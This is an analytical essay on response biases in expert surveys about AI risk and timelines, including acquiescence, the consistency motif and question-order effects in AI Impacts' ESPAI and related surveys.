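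ESPAI produced a similar combination without asking anyone to agree with a statement. Grace and colleagues found that 55% of respondents attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, on a balanced scale from "much less" to "much more". Different random subsets answered these two questions, but if both represent the whole sample, at least 25% held both views.

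A better test uses two of Field's other statements, that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" and that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. These can hardly both be true, though both could be false. Agreement was 37% for the first and 51% for the second, which add up to less than 100%, so possibly no one agreed with both. But respondents could also choose a neutral answer, which lowers the total, so some may have said yes to both without pushing it above 100%.

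The averages are more informative. On a scale from 1 to 5, sincere answers to two exactly opposite statements should add up to 6 on average, or to 6 or less if both statements could be false. Here the average sum was 6.45, or about 0.2 points too much agreement per statement. The excess is roughly three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A little acquiescence is a simpler explanation than the alternative that some respondents pictured near-term systems for one statement and distant ones for the other, though that may also have happened. The sum was lowest among safety researchers (6.28) and highest among people in industry (6.86), as one would expect if people with less settled views agree more readily, although both groups were small.

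Removing an excess of 0.2 would lower the headline result, the average answer on whether researchers should be concerned, only from 3.92 to about 3.7. The mild wording of the statement probably matters more. It leaves open how much concern is appropriate and how likely a catastrophe is, and few researchers would want to say that their colleagues should be unconcerned. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, a statement with which it is respectable to disagree. Social desirability could help explain both results, while acquiescence could help explain only the high agreement that researchers should be concerned.

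Acquiescence may matter more for Field's conclusion that experts fall into two worldviews, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Field inferred this from correlations between the statements. Yes-saying strengthens the correlations among the three "tool" statements and weakens the negative correlations between "tool" and "agent" statements, which can make a single range of opinion from relaxed to worried look like two separate clusters. If 10% of respondents were yes-sayers, each correlation would shift by about 0.09, while Field drew links only for correlations of at least 0.25. Yes-saying is therefore unlikely to explain the clusters entirely, but the weakest links in them are unreliable.

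### Is a catastrophe plausible?

Minority opinions are more exposed to acquiescence, including a much-quoted one about AI catastrophe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Its results cover 327 researchers, about 5% of those who qualified. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as severe as all-out nuclear war.

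Michael and colleagues did not include a reversed version. They offered four answers, from "agree" to "disagree", and left out a neutral one because they wanted people to consider where they stood. Respondents without a view could still call the question ill-posed, say they had too little information or decline to answer, which gave them some way to avoid agreeing by default.

The next table applies the model to this figure and to three of Field's.

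| Statement | Agreed | If 10% agree with anything | If 17% agree with anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 74% | 72% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 46% | 41% |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 37% | 31% |
| An AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible | 36% | 29% | 23% |

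So acquiescence could account for between a fifth and a third of the agreement with the catastrophe statement, though other answers in the survey suggest that the true effect was smaller. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in the field, while 51% agreed that some important problems would need built-in assumptions designed by experts. Nobody can consistently agree with both. The shares add up to 68%, so at least 32% disagreed with both, since the scale had no neutral answer. Both statements could be false, so this does not rule out acquiescence, but it does show that many of these researchers were willing to disagree.

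The pattern of agreement is also evidence against acquiescence. Of the 87% who expected their field's future impact to be good, 32% thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not. A habit of agreeing would tend to make people who agreed with one statement more likely to agree with the other. Women agreed with the catastrophe statement more often (46%) than the sample as a whole, but they agreed much less often than men that a model trained only on text could understand language (37% against 58%). A general tendency to agree can't explain why women agreed more often with one statement and less often with the other.

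Agreement with the survey's statements on artificial general intelligence (AGI) was also correlated. Among respondents who thought AGI should be a significant priority for the field, 74% agreed that recent work was a significant step towards it, compared with 37% of the others. The correlation is about 0.37, whereas if 10% of respondents agreed with every statement regardless of its content, that would produce a correlation of only about 0.09.

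Knowing what respondents meant by agreeing is a bigger problem than knowing whether they were sincere. The statement said only "plausible" and "could", so people could agree without expecting a catastrophe, and 36% is not the share who expect one. Some respondents objected that nuclear war was far too strong a comparison and said they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates how many are seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That may well be right, but respondents were responding to a narrower claim.

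### What remains in ESPAI

ESPAI mostly asks for probabilities, dates and ratings, but one question has answers worded as yes or no. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents read Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system may pursue a badly specified goal at the expense of things people care about, then said whether it "points at an important problem". Three of the five answers began with "yes", and 86% of respondents chose one of them. On the next question, which had balanced answer options, 31% thought the problem more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable. These results are consistent, since a problem can be important without being more urgent than others, but the 86% comes from the kind of question that makes agreement easy.

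Another question also presented only one side, the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. But only 29% of respondents rated the argument likely to be broadly correct, and 47% rated it unlikely.

Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. All eleven describe something bad, such as deepfakes, authoritarian control or AI systems with the wrong goals. Three of the four possible answers expressed at least some concern. For every scenario, more than 30% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and for false information 86% did.

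The list has no reassuring scenario, so a habit of giving high ratings looks the same as real worry. Up to three in ten respondents could have rated everything highly, but even then 80% of the rest would have been seriously concerned about false information. The wide range of results also suggests that people read the items, so the ranking of the scenarios is better evidence than the absolute levels. Anyone can check for the habit in the public data by counting how many people gave all eleven scenarios the same high rating.

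Grace and colleagues also listed eleven traits and, for each one, had respondents judge the chance that "at least some" of the leading AI systems of 2043 would have it. The median answer was "even chance" or higher for every trait except taking actions to attain power. The words "at least some" make high answers reasonable. If there are ten leading systems and each independently has a 10% chance of a trait, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The wording also rules out the usual test for acquiescence, which is whether people agree with opposite statements, because one system can be trustworthy while another is deceptive. Respondents' beliefs are enough to explain the high answers, though these data cannot exclude some acquiescence.

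One of the traits was that systems "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions", with a median of "even chance". A separate question asked whether users of *typical* state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The median there was "unlikely", and only 20% rated it better than even. (On the web page by AI Impacts, 5% chose "very unlikely", but then the shares add up to only 80%. The journal article has 26%.)

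Both questions describe something desirable and invite agreement, so acquiescence should raise both answers. It could explain the gap between them only if it were stronger in the list of eleven, where people may have answered faster. The fifteen extra years of research and the change from "typical" to "at least some" explain the gap much better. Since 61% thought explainable systems unlikely by 2028, these respondents can hardly have been agreeing out of habit.

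### Can anyone say yes to an empty box?

People who write a probability in an empty box have no statement to agree with, but their answers could still be biased in a similar way. A question about extinction makes people imagine extinction, and they may look for reasons it would happen before reasons it wouldn't. Or they may simply tend to write large numbers.

The ESPAI results give some support to this. When respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. When AI Impacts asked only about extinction or similar disempowerment, the means were between 14% and 19%, depending on the wording. If anything, these means should have been lower than 9%, because "extremely bad" also covers other disasters and that question told respondents to assume HLMI would exist. The medians differed less, so the increase came largely from people who gave high numbers. Listing the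 alternatives may also have reduced the probability respondents gave to the worst outcome, which would be a separate effect from acquiescence.

Regional differences may also reflect acquiescence. Grace and colleagues report a median extinction risk of 10% among respondents from Asia and 5% among those from North America and Europe. In the question with five outcomes, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every region, and respondents from Asia gave more probability than North Americans to extremely good outcomes. A cultural habit of giving high numbers would fit this pattern, since it has less room to operate when the five answers must total 100%. But many people answer 5% or 10%, so a small real difference can move a median from one to the other.

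ESPAI asks for dates in two formats that happen to work like a question and its reversed version. A larger number means HLMI comes sooner in the fixed-years format, where respondents give a probability, and later in the fixed-probabilities format, where they give a number of years. A general habit of writing large numbers would therefore produce earlier dates in the fixed-years format. That format produces later dates, so this habit cannot be the main influence on them.

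In experiments that Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reviewed in 1994, some people judged the probability that an event would happen and others the probability that it would not. The two averages added up to roughly 100%, whereas acquiescence would have pushed the total higher. ESPAI did not ask anyone for the probability that humanity avoids extinction, so nobody has confirmed this for AI risk, but acquiescence is a poor explanation for a median of 5%.

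## The consistency motif and agreement between one person's answers

Two answers can also match because one influenced the other. Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues call this the consistency motif in *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (2003). People want to look consistent and rational, so they search for similarities between questions and make their answers fit together.

An AI researcher might expect HLMI by 2035 and, later in the same survey, put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The researcher may have held both opinions for years, in which case the answers reflect a coherent belief. Or the researcher may have had no opinion about catastrophe and derived the 20% from an implicit theory, such as the general idea that technologies which arrive quickly escape control. If the researcher instead picked an alarming probability to match the alarming date, the cause is the consistency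 motif.

Leaving out the question about dates would help to tell these explanations apart. A researcher with a settled belief would still write 20%, while one who would have chosen 20% to match an earlier answer might write 5% instead. An implicit theory could lead to either result, since people can think about dates without being asked about them.

Implicit theories are not always errors in a survey of opinion. An expert who thinks AI would be dangerous if it arrived early, and answers the questions on timelines and risk accordingly, has reported a real belief. But readers are mistaken if they count the two answers as separate pieces of evidence about AI, because one idea produced both.

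### Opinions that form during the survey

Podsakoff and Organ warned about the consistency motif in a 1986 review of research that relies on self-reports, based on earlier work rather than an experiment. In a 1988 theoretical article, Jack Feldman and John Lynch proposed a mechanism. They argued that many opinions do not exist until someone asks for them. A respondent who has to form one will use an earlier answer if it comes to mind easily, seems relevant, and nothing better is available. The two answers then support each other, even though the survey created the connection between them.

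Pierre Chandon and colleagues measured an effect of this kind in 2005. In three large field studies, they compared customers who had answered questions about what they intended to buy with similar customers whom nobody had asked. They estimated both groups' prior intentions statistically and found that the correlation between those intentions and later purchases was, on average, 58% higher among the customers who had answered the questions. David Harrison and colleagues (1996) had people think aloud as they answered a questionnaire, and linked common method variance to the way earlier items carry over into later answers.

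In the best-known demonstration, from 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top half offered between 57% and 107% more than the rest, depending on the product. Yet over 95% offered more for a cordless keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness.

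The effect may be much smaller than the original study found. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried the same manipulation with ordinary goods in 2012, and arbitrary numbers had very little influence on the prices people offered. But even if the effect is small, sensible relations among a person's answers do not show that the starting level was right. An AI researcher who could as easily have started at 1% as at 10% can still give answers that fit together perfectly.

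### Do four questions confirm the 5%?

AI Impacts' case for the 5% figure compares answers to the five-outcome question, which came early in ESPAI, with answers to the three direct extinction questions, one of which each person received at the end. The argument runs as follows:

1. All four questions ask about roughly the same danger.
2. Respondents answer each question afresh, so if the result depended on the wording, the medians would differ.
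3. The medians are nearly the same.
4. Therefore the 5% figure does not depend on how one asks.

The second premise is the doubtful one. The five-outcome question was the only one in the survey that respondents could not skip, so everyone who reached the extinction question had already given a probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", most of them less than 15 minutes earlier. This meets all of Feldman and Lynch's conditions for reusing an answer: the earlier number is easy to remember, it is obviously relevant, and few respondents have a better-developed opinion to use instead.

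If this account is right, people without a ready opinion should be the most likely to repeat their earlier answer. The results fit this, since the two medians matched only among respondents who had thought little about the subject. Among those who had thought a lot, the median rose from 5% on one question to 9% on the other. This evidence is only suggestive, because people who know the subject may also see more difference between the questions.

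AI Impacts defends the figure partly by pointing out that respondents received the versions at random. Random assignment also shows that not everyone copied their answer. On the five-outcome question, 38% of respondents gave at least 10%, and the share should have been about the same in each random group. Grace and colleagues report that on the direct questions, the share was 47% for the broadest version, 51% for the one about losing control of AI, and 41% for the one limited to the next hundred years. So at least nine, thirteen and three in every hundred people, respectively, must have moved up to 10% or more.

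Many respondents could have repeated their earlier answer even though the mean was 9% on the five-outcome question and 16% on the broadest extinction question. If half of respondents, also averaging 9%, repeated their earlier number exactly, the other half would need to average about 23%, which is quite believable. If 80% repeated it, the rest would need to average 45%, which is much less believable.

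Random assignment also doesn't remove the influence of the five-outcome question, which all three groups had answered beforehand. If many people started from the number they gave there, the three versions would produce similar answers even if their wording would have affected people who hadn't answered the earlier question.

AI Impacts also points out that the medians have hardly changed since 2016. This is a good defence of their level, because the 2016 round had only one question of this type and its median was already 5%, so respondents cannot have copied that number from their answer to a similar question. But AI Impacts deliberately keeps its questions almost identical from one round to the next. Getting the same answer in three different years therefore shows that the answer is stable, but doesn't show that a different question would produce it.

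A survey of different people is a more independent check than a second answer from the same person. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from two of the same conferences in 2019 and, according to Grace (2022), found a median of 2% for extremely bad outcomes with a similar but not identical question. Timing may explain part of the difference from the later ESPAI rounds, but the median was already 5% in the 2016 round, before Zhang's survey.

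Comparing medians can miss differences between answers because people favor round numbers. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave them at least 10%. About a fifth therefore gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and probably most of these wrote exactly 5%. Roughly eight in every hundred respondents could move from 5% to a lower number, or twelve to a higher one, without changing the median.

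The objection therefore rules out treating the extinction questions as independent confirmation of the 5% median. The median still stands as the result of the five-outcome question, which 2,704 people answered. Grace and colleagues' more modest conclusion, that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk, also stands, since 58% of respondents gave at least 5% on that question alone.

The consistency motif also weakens Grace and colleagues' suggestion that, because the answers were close, most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined may have involved extinction or similar disempowerment. The answers would be just as close if respondents had first thought of mass unemployment or dictatorship, answered 5%, and then repeated that figure when asked about extinction.

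A survey could largely settle the matter by omitting the five-outcome question for a random half of respondents and comparing their answers to the extinction question with everyone else's. About 1,320 people received the broadest version of the extinction question in 2023, so each half would have about 660. With groups that size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of about six percentage points in the share who give at least 10%. If the halves gave similar answers, AI Impacts could fairly claim that the answers to its questions confirm one another. If they differed, the earlier question would have influenced the later answers, either through the number people wrote or through its wording and mention of extinction. The 2023 data cannot provide this comparison because no one was allowed to skip the five-outcome question.

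### If one person had given both dates

Answers to two nearly equivalent questions can differ widely when different people give them, as ESPAI's timing questions show. Forecasts from 1,714 respondents put an even chance of HLMI at 2047, while forecasts from 774 others put an even chance of FAOL at 2116, about 70 years later. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. Its causes are uncertain but may include the questions that came before FAOL.

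Suppose each person had forecast both. Someone who had just written 2047 for all tasks (HLMI) would probably notice that 2116 looks odd for all occupations (FAOL) and choose an earlier year. Respondents who saw HLMI first might put both events around 2050, while those who saw FAOL first might put both around 2110. A survey using either order would look more reliable than the real one, but the forecasts from the two orders would differ by about 60 years.

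Comparing the questions might also make people think harder, so some of the resulting reduction in the gap between their answers could be an improvement. But the agreement alone wouldn't show which date was closer to the truth. AI Impacts kept the groups separate, and the inconsistency it found is more informative than consistent answers would have been.

Agreement means more when respondents cannot easily see what their answers imply. ESPAI also asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how far it had advanced towards human-level performance in that time. Grace and colleagues extrapolated from these answers and got a median of 19 years until the area reached human level, compared with 24 years for HLMI in the direct forecast. A respondent who wanted the two to match would have had to do the same extrapolation. However, progress in one area is weak evidence of when machines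 will be able to do everything, and 19 years is far below the 93 years that respondents gave for FAOL.

### How hard do people try to be consistent?

Some ESPAI respondents contradicted themselves within a single question. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers from 206 participants who gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a higher probability that HLMI would exist within ten years than within twenty. That is about 7% of the participants who answered questions about dates, and 3% of the answers. In another 117 answers, the probabilities added up to 100%, which suggests that the respondents thought they were dividing 100% among the periods.

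These mistakes are evidence that respondents don't carefully check their answers against one another. They are weaker evidence against copying, because repeating a remembered number takes less effort than checking, and a hurried respondent might well copy an earlier answer without checking for consistency.

The 2026 survey at Harvard University is more useful here because people answered the same question twice. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 people chose a range for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment before and after an event. The event lasted about an hour and consisted of a talk by Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI threatens extinction, followed by a moderated conversation and audience questions. Afterwards, 54 people chose the same range, 29 a higher one and 6 a lower one.

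More than a third of the audience changed an answer they had given an hour before, despite any wish to be consistent. This doesn't show that the consistency motif is weak in ordinary surveys, where nobody presents arguments between the two questions. Some people may also have chosen a higher range because they knew what the speaker thought. Most of the ranges were 15 or 20 percentage points wide, so the 54 people who chose the same range both times may still have changed their minds a little.

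Another 24 people answered only after the event. Comparing them with the 89 would show whether an earlier answer constrains later ones, much as omitting ESPAI's five-outcome question would. The comparison would be less reliable because missing the first survey was not random, and people who arrived late or ignored the first invitation may differ in other ways.

The consistency motif could also have produced an association in the Harvard survey. People who said they had known little about the arguments before that day moved the most, with 60% choosing a higher range, compared with none of the ten who called themselves experts. Soares and his co-author, Greg Kestin, conclude that such events mainly persuade newcomers. But they asked about prior knowledge only at the end, when people who had just changed an answer may have concluded that they couldn't have known much, and people who hadn't may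 have felt better informed. Podsakoff and colleagues warn that the motif is especially troublesome when people describe their own past. Newcomers probably are easier to persuade, but the evidence would be much stronger if the survey had asked about prior knowledge before the talk.

### Worldviews on one form

Stable ratings over a few minutes are poor evidence of a worldview, because people can remember and repeat their earlier ratings even if they hold the opinion loosely. Field, however, took the small changes in people's ratings after the short readings as support for "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews".

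The correlations between different statements are harder to dismiss. Respondents who wanted AGI built soon gave an average rating of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who wanted it never to be built gave 1.8. This could be sound reasoning, since a reliable off switch is a good reason to worry less about building AGI. It could also be rationalization, if respondents first decided whether they wanted AGI and then judged the statement to fit.

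One of the nine statements provides a partial check on whether the survey's format alone made answers correlate. More than half of respondents agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about, and Field found that this opinion had little relation to the others. Respondents rated this statement on the same scale and in the same sitting as the rest, so if the format alone had produced the correlations, this opinion should have correlated with the others too. The opinions in Field's clusters must therefore be connected by their content, though the connection may still be an implicit theory that respondents applied on the spot.

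### Do short timelines go with high risk?

People who follow the debate about AI often assume that those who expect powerful AI soon also consider it more dangerous. One reason for a real link is that researchers have less time to learn how to control AI if it arrives early. Questions with a deadline also create an arithmetical link, because a catastrophe before 2100 is less likely if powerful AI is unlikely to exist before 2090. ESPAI's five-outcome question avoids the arithmetical link because respondents answer it on the assumption that HLMI will exist at some point.

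Few correlations between respondents' answers have been published. The organizers of a 2026 meeting of leaders and thinkers on existential risk surveyed the participants that February. Among the 59 who allowed publication of their answers, the year in which they gave AGI an even chance correlated at −0.25 with their probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, so earlier dates tended to go with higher risk estimates. The 2100 cutoff can explain little of this, because all the dates fell between 2027 and 2045. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

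Implicit theories could produce a correlation of −0.25 if a quarter of the respondents, or about 15 people, worked out the risk from the date by a shared rule, "the sooner, the worse", while everyone else's two answers were unrelated. This assumes that both groups have the same averages and spread, in which case the size of the correlation equals the share of people who use the rule.

Podsakoff and colleagues use Cote and Buckley's figures to calculate that measures of two unrelated attitudes would typically correlate at 0.23. The method of measurement accounts for about 41% of the variance in attitude measures, more than in most measures, and the method influences on two such measures correlate at 0.56. Multiplying these figures gives 0.23. For measures of job performance and satisfaction, the same calculation gives only 0.07. Forecasts about AGI are probably closer to attitudes than to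 job performance, because nobody can check them yet. So implicit theories and other influences of the shared questionnaire could together account for nearly all of the −0.25 correlation. The first guess of 0.1, from the wider evidence, would account for less than half.

The choice of participants may have had the opposite effect. People who expect AGI late and consider it fairly safe have little reason to attend a meeting on existential risk. Those who expect it late and still attend are likely to be unusually worried about it. This would make any link between early dates and high risk look weaker in the sample, so the correlation among AI experts in general could be either stronger or weaker than −0.25.

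The "timelines" that correlated strongly with views on risk in Field's survey were preferences about when to build AGI, not forecasts, so that correlation doesn't add to the evidence here. Another statement in the survey, that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", combines a date with a judgment about worry. Someone who expects AGI in ten years and isn't worried might agree with it, and so might someone who expects it in a century. Part of its correlation with other opinions about risk therefore comes from its wording.

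The ESPAI results give mixed evidence that researchers follow the rule "the sooner, the worse". Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. If researchers had generally followed the rule, one would expect the risk estimates to rise. Yet respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others and gave a higher median on the direct extinction questions. They also gave more probability to extremely good outcomes than North Americans did, so some people may follow a different rule, that early AI will have larger effects of every kind.

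Comparisons between years or regions cannot show whether the individuals who forecast early dates are the ones who see high risk, but the public ESPAI data can. Grace and colleagues did not report this correlation, but roughly 1,700 people gave both an HLMI forecast and an answer to the five-outcome question, enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from zero. An analyst should calculate it separately for the two date formats, since the format itself changes the dates. A shared questionnaire might produce a correlation of about −0.1 even between unrelated opinions. A correlation near −0.5 would be hard to explain unless many researchers believed that an early arrival is more dangerous, though it would not show whether they are right.

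## Item-context effects of earlier questions and examples

An earlier question can change a later answer even if the respondent doesn't care about being consistent. Survey researchers call this an item-context effect, which is a change in an answer caused by the surrounding questions, examples or instructions. The consistency motif produces some of these changes, but a respondent who has just spent a minute thinking about surgeons may also still have them in mind when answering the next question, about automation.

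Item-context effects can distort both respondents' estimates and the correlations between their answers. A context that makes most respondents more pessimistic raises the median risk estimate, while one that leads them to base a later answer on an earlier one strengthens the correlation between the two.

### How an earlier question acts on a later one

The psychologist Roger Tourangeau and colleagues divide answering a survey question into four steps. Respondents interpret the question, recall relevant facts and feelings, combine these into a judgment, and fit the judgment to the answer format. At each step, an earlier item can shift the later answer towards it (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). The table gives invented examples from a survey about AI.

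| Step | Pull towards the earlier item | Push away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | After a question about surgeons, "all occupations" seems to require skilled hands as well as intelligence | After rating misinformation, someone takes "extremely bad outcomes" to mean dangers not yet covered |
| Recall | A question about engineered viruses brings viruses to mind when the respondent estimates the risk of catastrophe | Someone notices this influence and deliberately leaves viruses out of the estimate |
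| Judge | Someone who has just dated the last job to be automated starts from that year | Next to human extinction, mass unemployment looks like a mild outcome |
| Report | Someone who has called one risk "extreme" gives the next a similar rating | Someone who has given a serious risk the top rating marks the next one down to show the difference |

Context can shift answers in either direction, so researchers can easily blame it for almost any odd result after the fact. To show that context matters, they need to vary it at random.

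### Happiness, dating and politics

In 1988 Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz asked American students how happy they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. The answers correlated at −0.12 when the question about life came first and at 0.66 when the question about dating came first.

In 1991, Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked people how satisfied they were with their lives and with their relationships. The correlation between the answers was 0.32 when the life question came first and 0.67 when the relationship question came first. But when an introduction announced both questions together, the correlation fell to 0.18, presumably because people then took the life question to be about everything except their relationship.

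The order effect did not replicate, so an earlier question does not reliably inflate a correlation. Klein and colleagues repeated the 1991 comparison with more than 7,000 people in the Many Labs 2 project (2018). The correlation was 0.38 with the relationship question first and 0.44 with the life question first, a small difference in the opposite direction. The original groups had only about 50 people each, so the first result was probably a large overestimate.

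There is stronger evidence that earlier questions can change the level of people's answers. In 2009 the polling company Gallup asked a random half of its respondents about politics before asking them to rate their lives from 0 to 10. The economist Angus Deaton reported in 2012 that these people rated their lives about 0.6 points lower than the other half did, an effect slightly smaller than the effect of being unemployed. Gallup later added a question about personal life between the two topics, which removed most of the difference.

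A few earlier questions about politics changed how people rated their own lives, a subject they know a good deal about. Few AI researchers have thought as much about the date of full automation as people have about their own lives, so there is little reason to expect their forecasts to be more stable than those ratings.

### Seventy years between tasks and occupations

The largest difference in ESPAI that might be an item-context effect is the 69-year gap between its 2023 forecasts for HLMI (2047) and FAOL (2116). Grace and colleagues report that the gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

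AI Impacts seems to have regarded the two as routes to the same event, since its questionnaire (AI Impacts 2022) labels a block of questions about occupations "HLMI via jobs".

The gap is just as clear in the raw answers published in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), so it does not come from fitting and averaging curves. The table shows those answers alongside the differences between the two sets of questions.

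| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Earlier questions about jobs | No | Four occupations, then the last job to be automated |
| Instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted | Yes | No |
| Longest period in the fixed-years format | 40 years | 50 years |
| Median number of years until an even chance | 20 | 70 |
| Median probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

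The four occupations were truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Respondents then named an existing job they expected to be among the last that machines could fully take over, and also estimated when this would become possible. In the 2022 questionnaire, the FAOL question came directly after another timing question with the same three answer boxes.

One difference, the 40-year limit, can't explain the gap, because people in the fixed-probabilities format saw no such limit and their median answers still differed by 50 years. The limit was a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would remain comparable.

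The instruction about science is a more plausible explanation. People who forecast FAOL could allow for a war or a collapse that halts research, whereas people who forecast HLMI had to ignore such events. This difference may explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. When Adamczewski applied the original method, the FAOL forecast reached 20% in 2051, by which time the HLMI forecast had already passed 50%. If the two events are the same and the instruction explains the whole gap, respondents must have seen at least a 60% chance (1 − 0.20/0.50) of a disruption severe enough to prevent full automation by 2051, which would be remarkably pessimistic.

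The earlier questions about jobs are a more promising candidate for a context effect. FAOL cannot arrive before machines can do the last job, so someone who has just estimated when that will happen has a minimum for the next answer. Changes between the 2022 and 2023 rounds fit this idea. In the fixed-probabilities format, with the most extreme answers excluded, the average date for an even chance of automating the last job moved 32 years earlier, while the date for FAOL moved 38 years earlier and the date for HLMI only 12. The FAOL date therefore moved by roughly as much as the date in the question before it, and by much more than the HLMI date, although HLMI is supposedly the same event. The evidence is weak, since the 95% confidence intervals run from about 5 to 59 years for the last job and from 13 to 62 for FAOL. Those two dates should also move together because they concern nearly the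 same thing.

Respondents may also have understood "occupations" differently from "tasks". In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues say their experience of testing the questions suggests that people may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. It also suggests that people may take FAOL to mean that employers actually replace their workers, although the instructions excluded this.

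The jobs respondents named as the last to be automated count somewhat against the idea about physical work. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts, media and sport (39). If respondents had been thinking mainly of manual skill, they would probably have named plumbers and electricians more often.

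Adamczewski's finding that opinion on FAOL is split gives some support to the idea about replacing workers. For 2080 and 2100, many of the fitted curves are close to 0% and many others are close to 100%, which is not true for HLMI. The split could come from two groups of respondents understanding the question differently, but it could also come from the two answer formats.

### The experiment that would separate the causes

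ESPAI cannot determine how much each cause contributed. AI Impacts assigned people to the two questions at random, so differences between the people are not the problem. The trouble is that wording, instruction and earlier questions all changed together. If they added *w*, *i* and *q* years to the forecast, the survey shows only that

w + i + q = 69

Many combinations satisfy this equation. Wording could account for all 69 years, or the earlier questions could account for 60 and the instruction for 9. One of the three could also have made the gap smaller.

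An experiment could separate them by varying each one independently:

1. Ask about every task or about every occupation.
2. Include or omit the instruction to assume undisrupted science.
3. Ask about the four occupations and the last job beforehand, or don't.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, of which ESPAI has used two. Everyone given the fixed-years format should see the same periods. In 2023, 2,488 people answered one of the two questions, enough for 311 in each group. To measure the effect of the earlier questions, an analyst would compare the four groups that had answered them with the four that had not, with 1,244 people on each side. Judging by the spread of past answers, this would be enough to detect an effect of about 20 years.

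The effects may not add up. Dating the last job might matter a great deal before a question about occupations but hardly at all before one about tasks. An analyst with all eight groups could see this too. A survey with less room could add just a version of the FAOL question without the questions about jobs. If its date fell close to 2047, the earlier questions would be the main cause.

Even then, 2047 would not necessarily be the better forecast. "All occupations" and "every task" both depend on the hardest case, and naming the last job makes people think about a hard case. Without that prompt, people who forecast HLMI may have pictured a typical task and given too early a date. On the other hand, thinking about surgeons may have made answers worse by reminding people of licensing rules and nervous patients, which the instructions told them to ignore.

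Most authors quote only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, and seven reported either forecast. Six of those gave only HLMI and one gave both. To prevent selective quoting, Adamczewski recommends combining the answers to both questions. Doing so, with a median instead of the mean, gives an even chance by 2073. This is fairer than choosing the date one prefers, but if many respondents misread one of the questions, the combined date includes their error. A reader who sees only 2073 also won't know that the answers depend so heavily on how AI Impacts asks.

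### A narrower question with a higher answer

The wording of a question can also bring particular ideas to mind, as may have happened with one of the three versions of AI Impacts' question about extinction or similar disempowerment.

| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
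| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The version with a time limit had a lower mean and a smaller share of high answers, as it should, because an outcome within 100 years cannot be more probable than the same outcome at any time. The version about control drew higher answers than the broader version, even though the broader version includes it.

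The same thing had happened the year before. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) offered two explanations. The random groups may have differed by chance, or respondents may have used the representativeness heuristic, judging a story's probability by how well it fits their picture of the world.

The difference between the two means was 4.8 percentage points in 2022, when only about 150 people answered each version, and chance was a reasonable explanation. Chance is a much less reasonable explanation now, because the 2023 difference was 3.2 points in the same direction, or 2.7 standard errors. If the true means were equal, a combined difference this large across the two rounds would occur about twice in a thousand tries.

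The other explanation has a close precedent in a 1982 study, in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, but the estimates for it were about three times as high because the invasion supplied a reason for the break. "Human inability to control" AI may likewise supply a reason for extinction that people do not think of for themselves.

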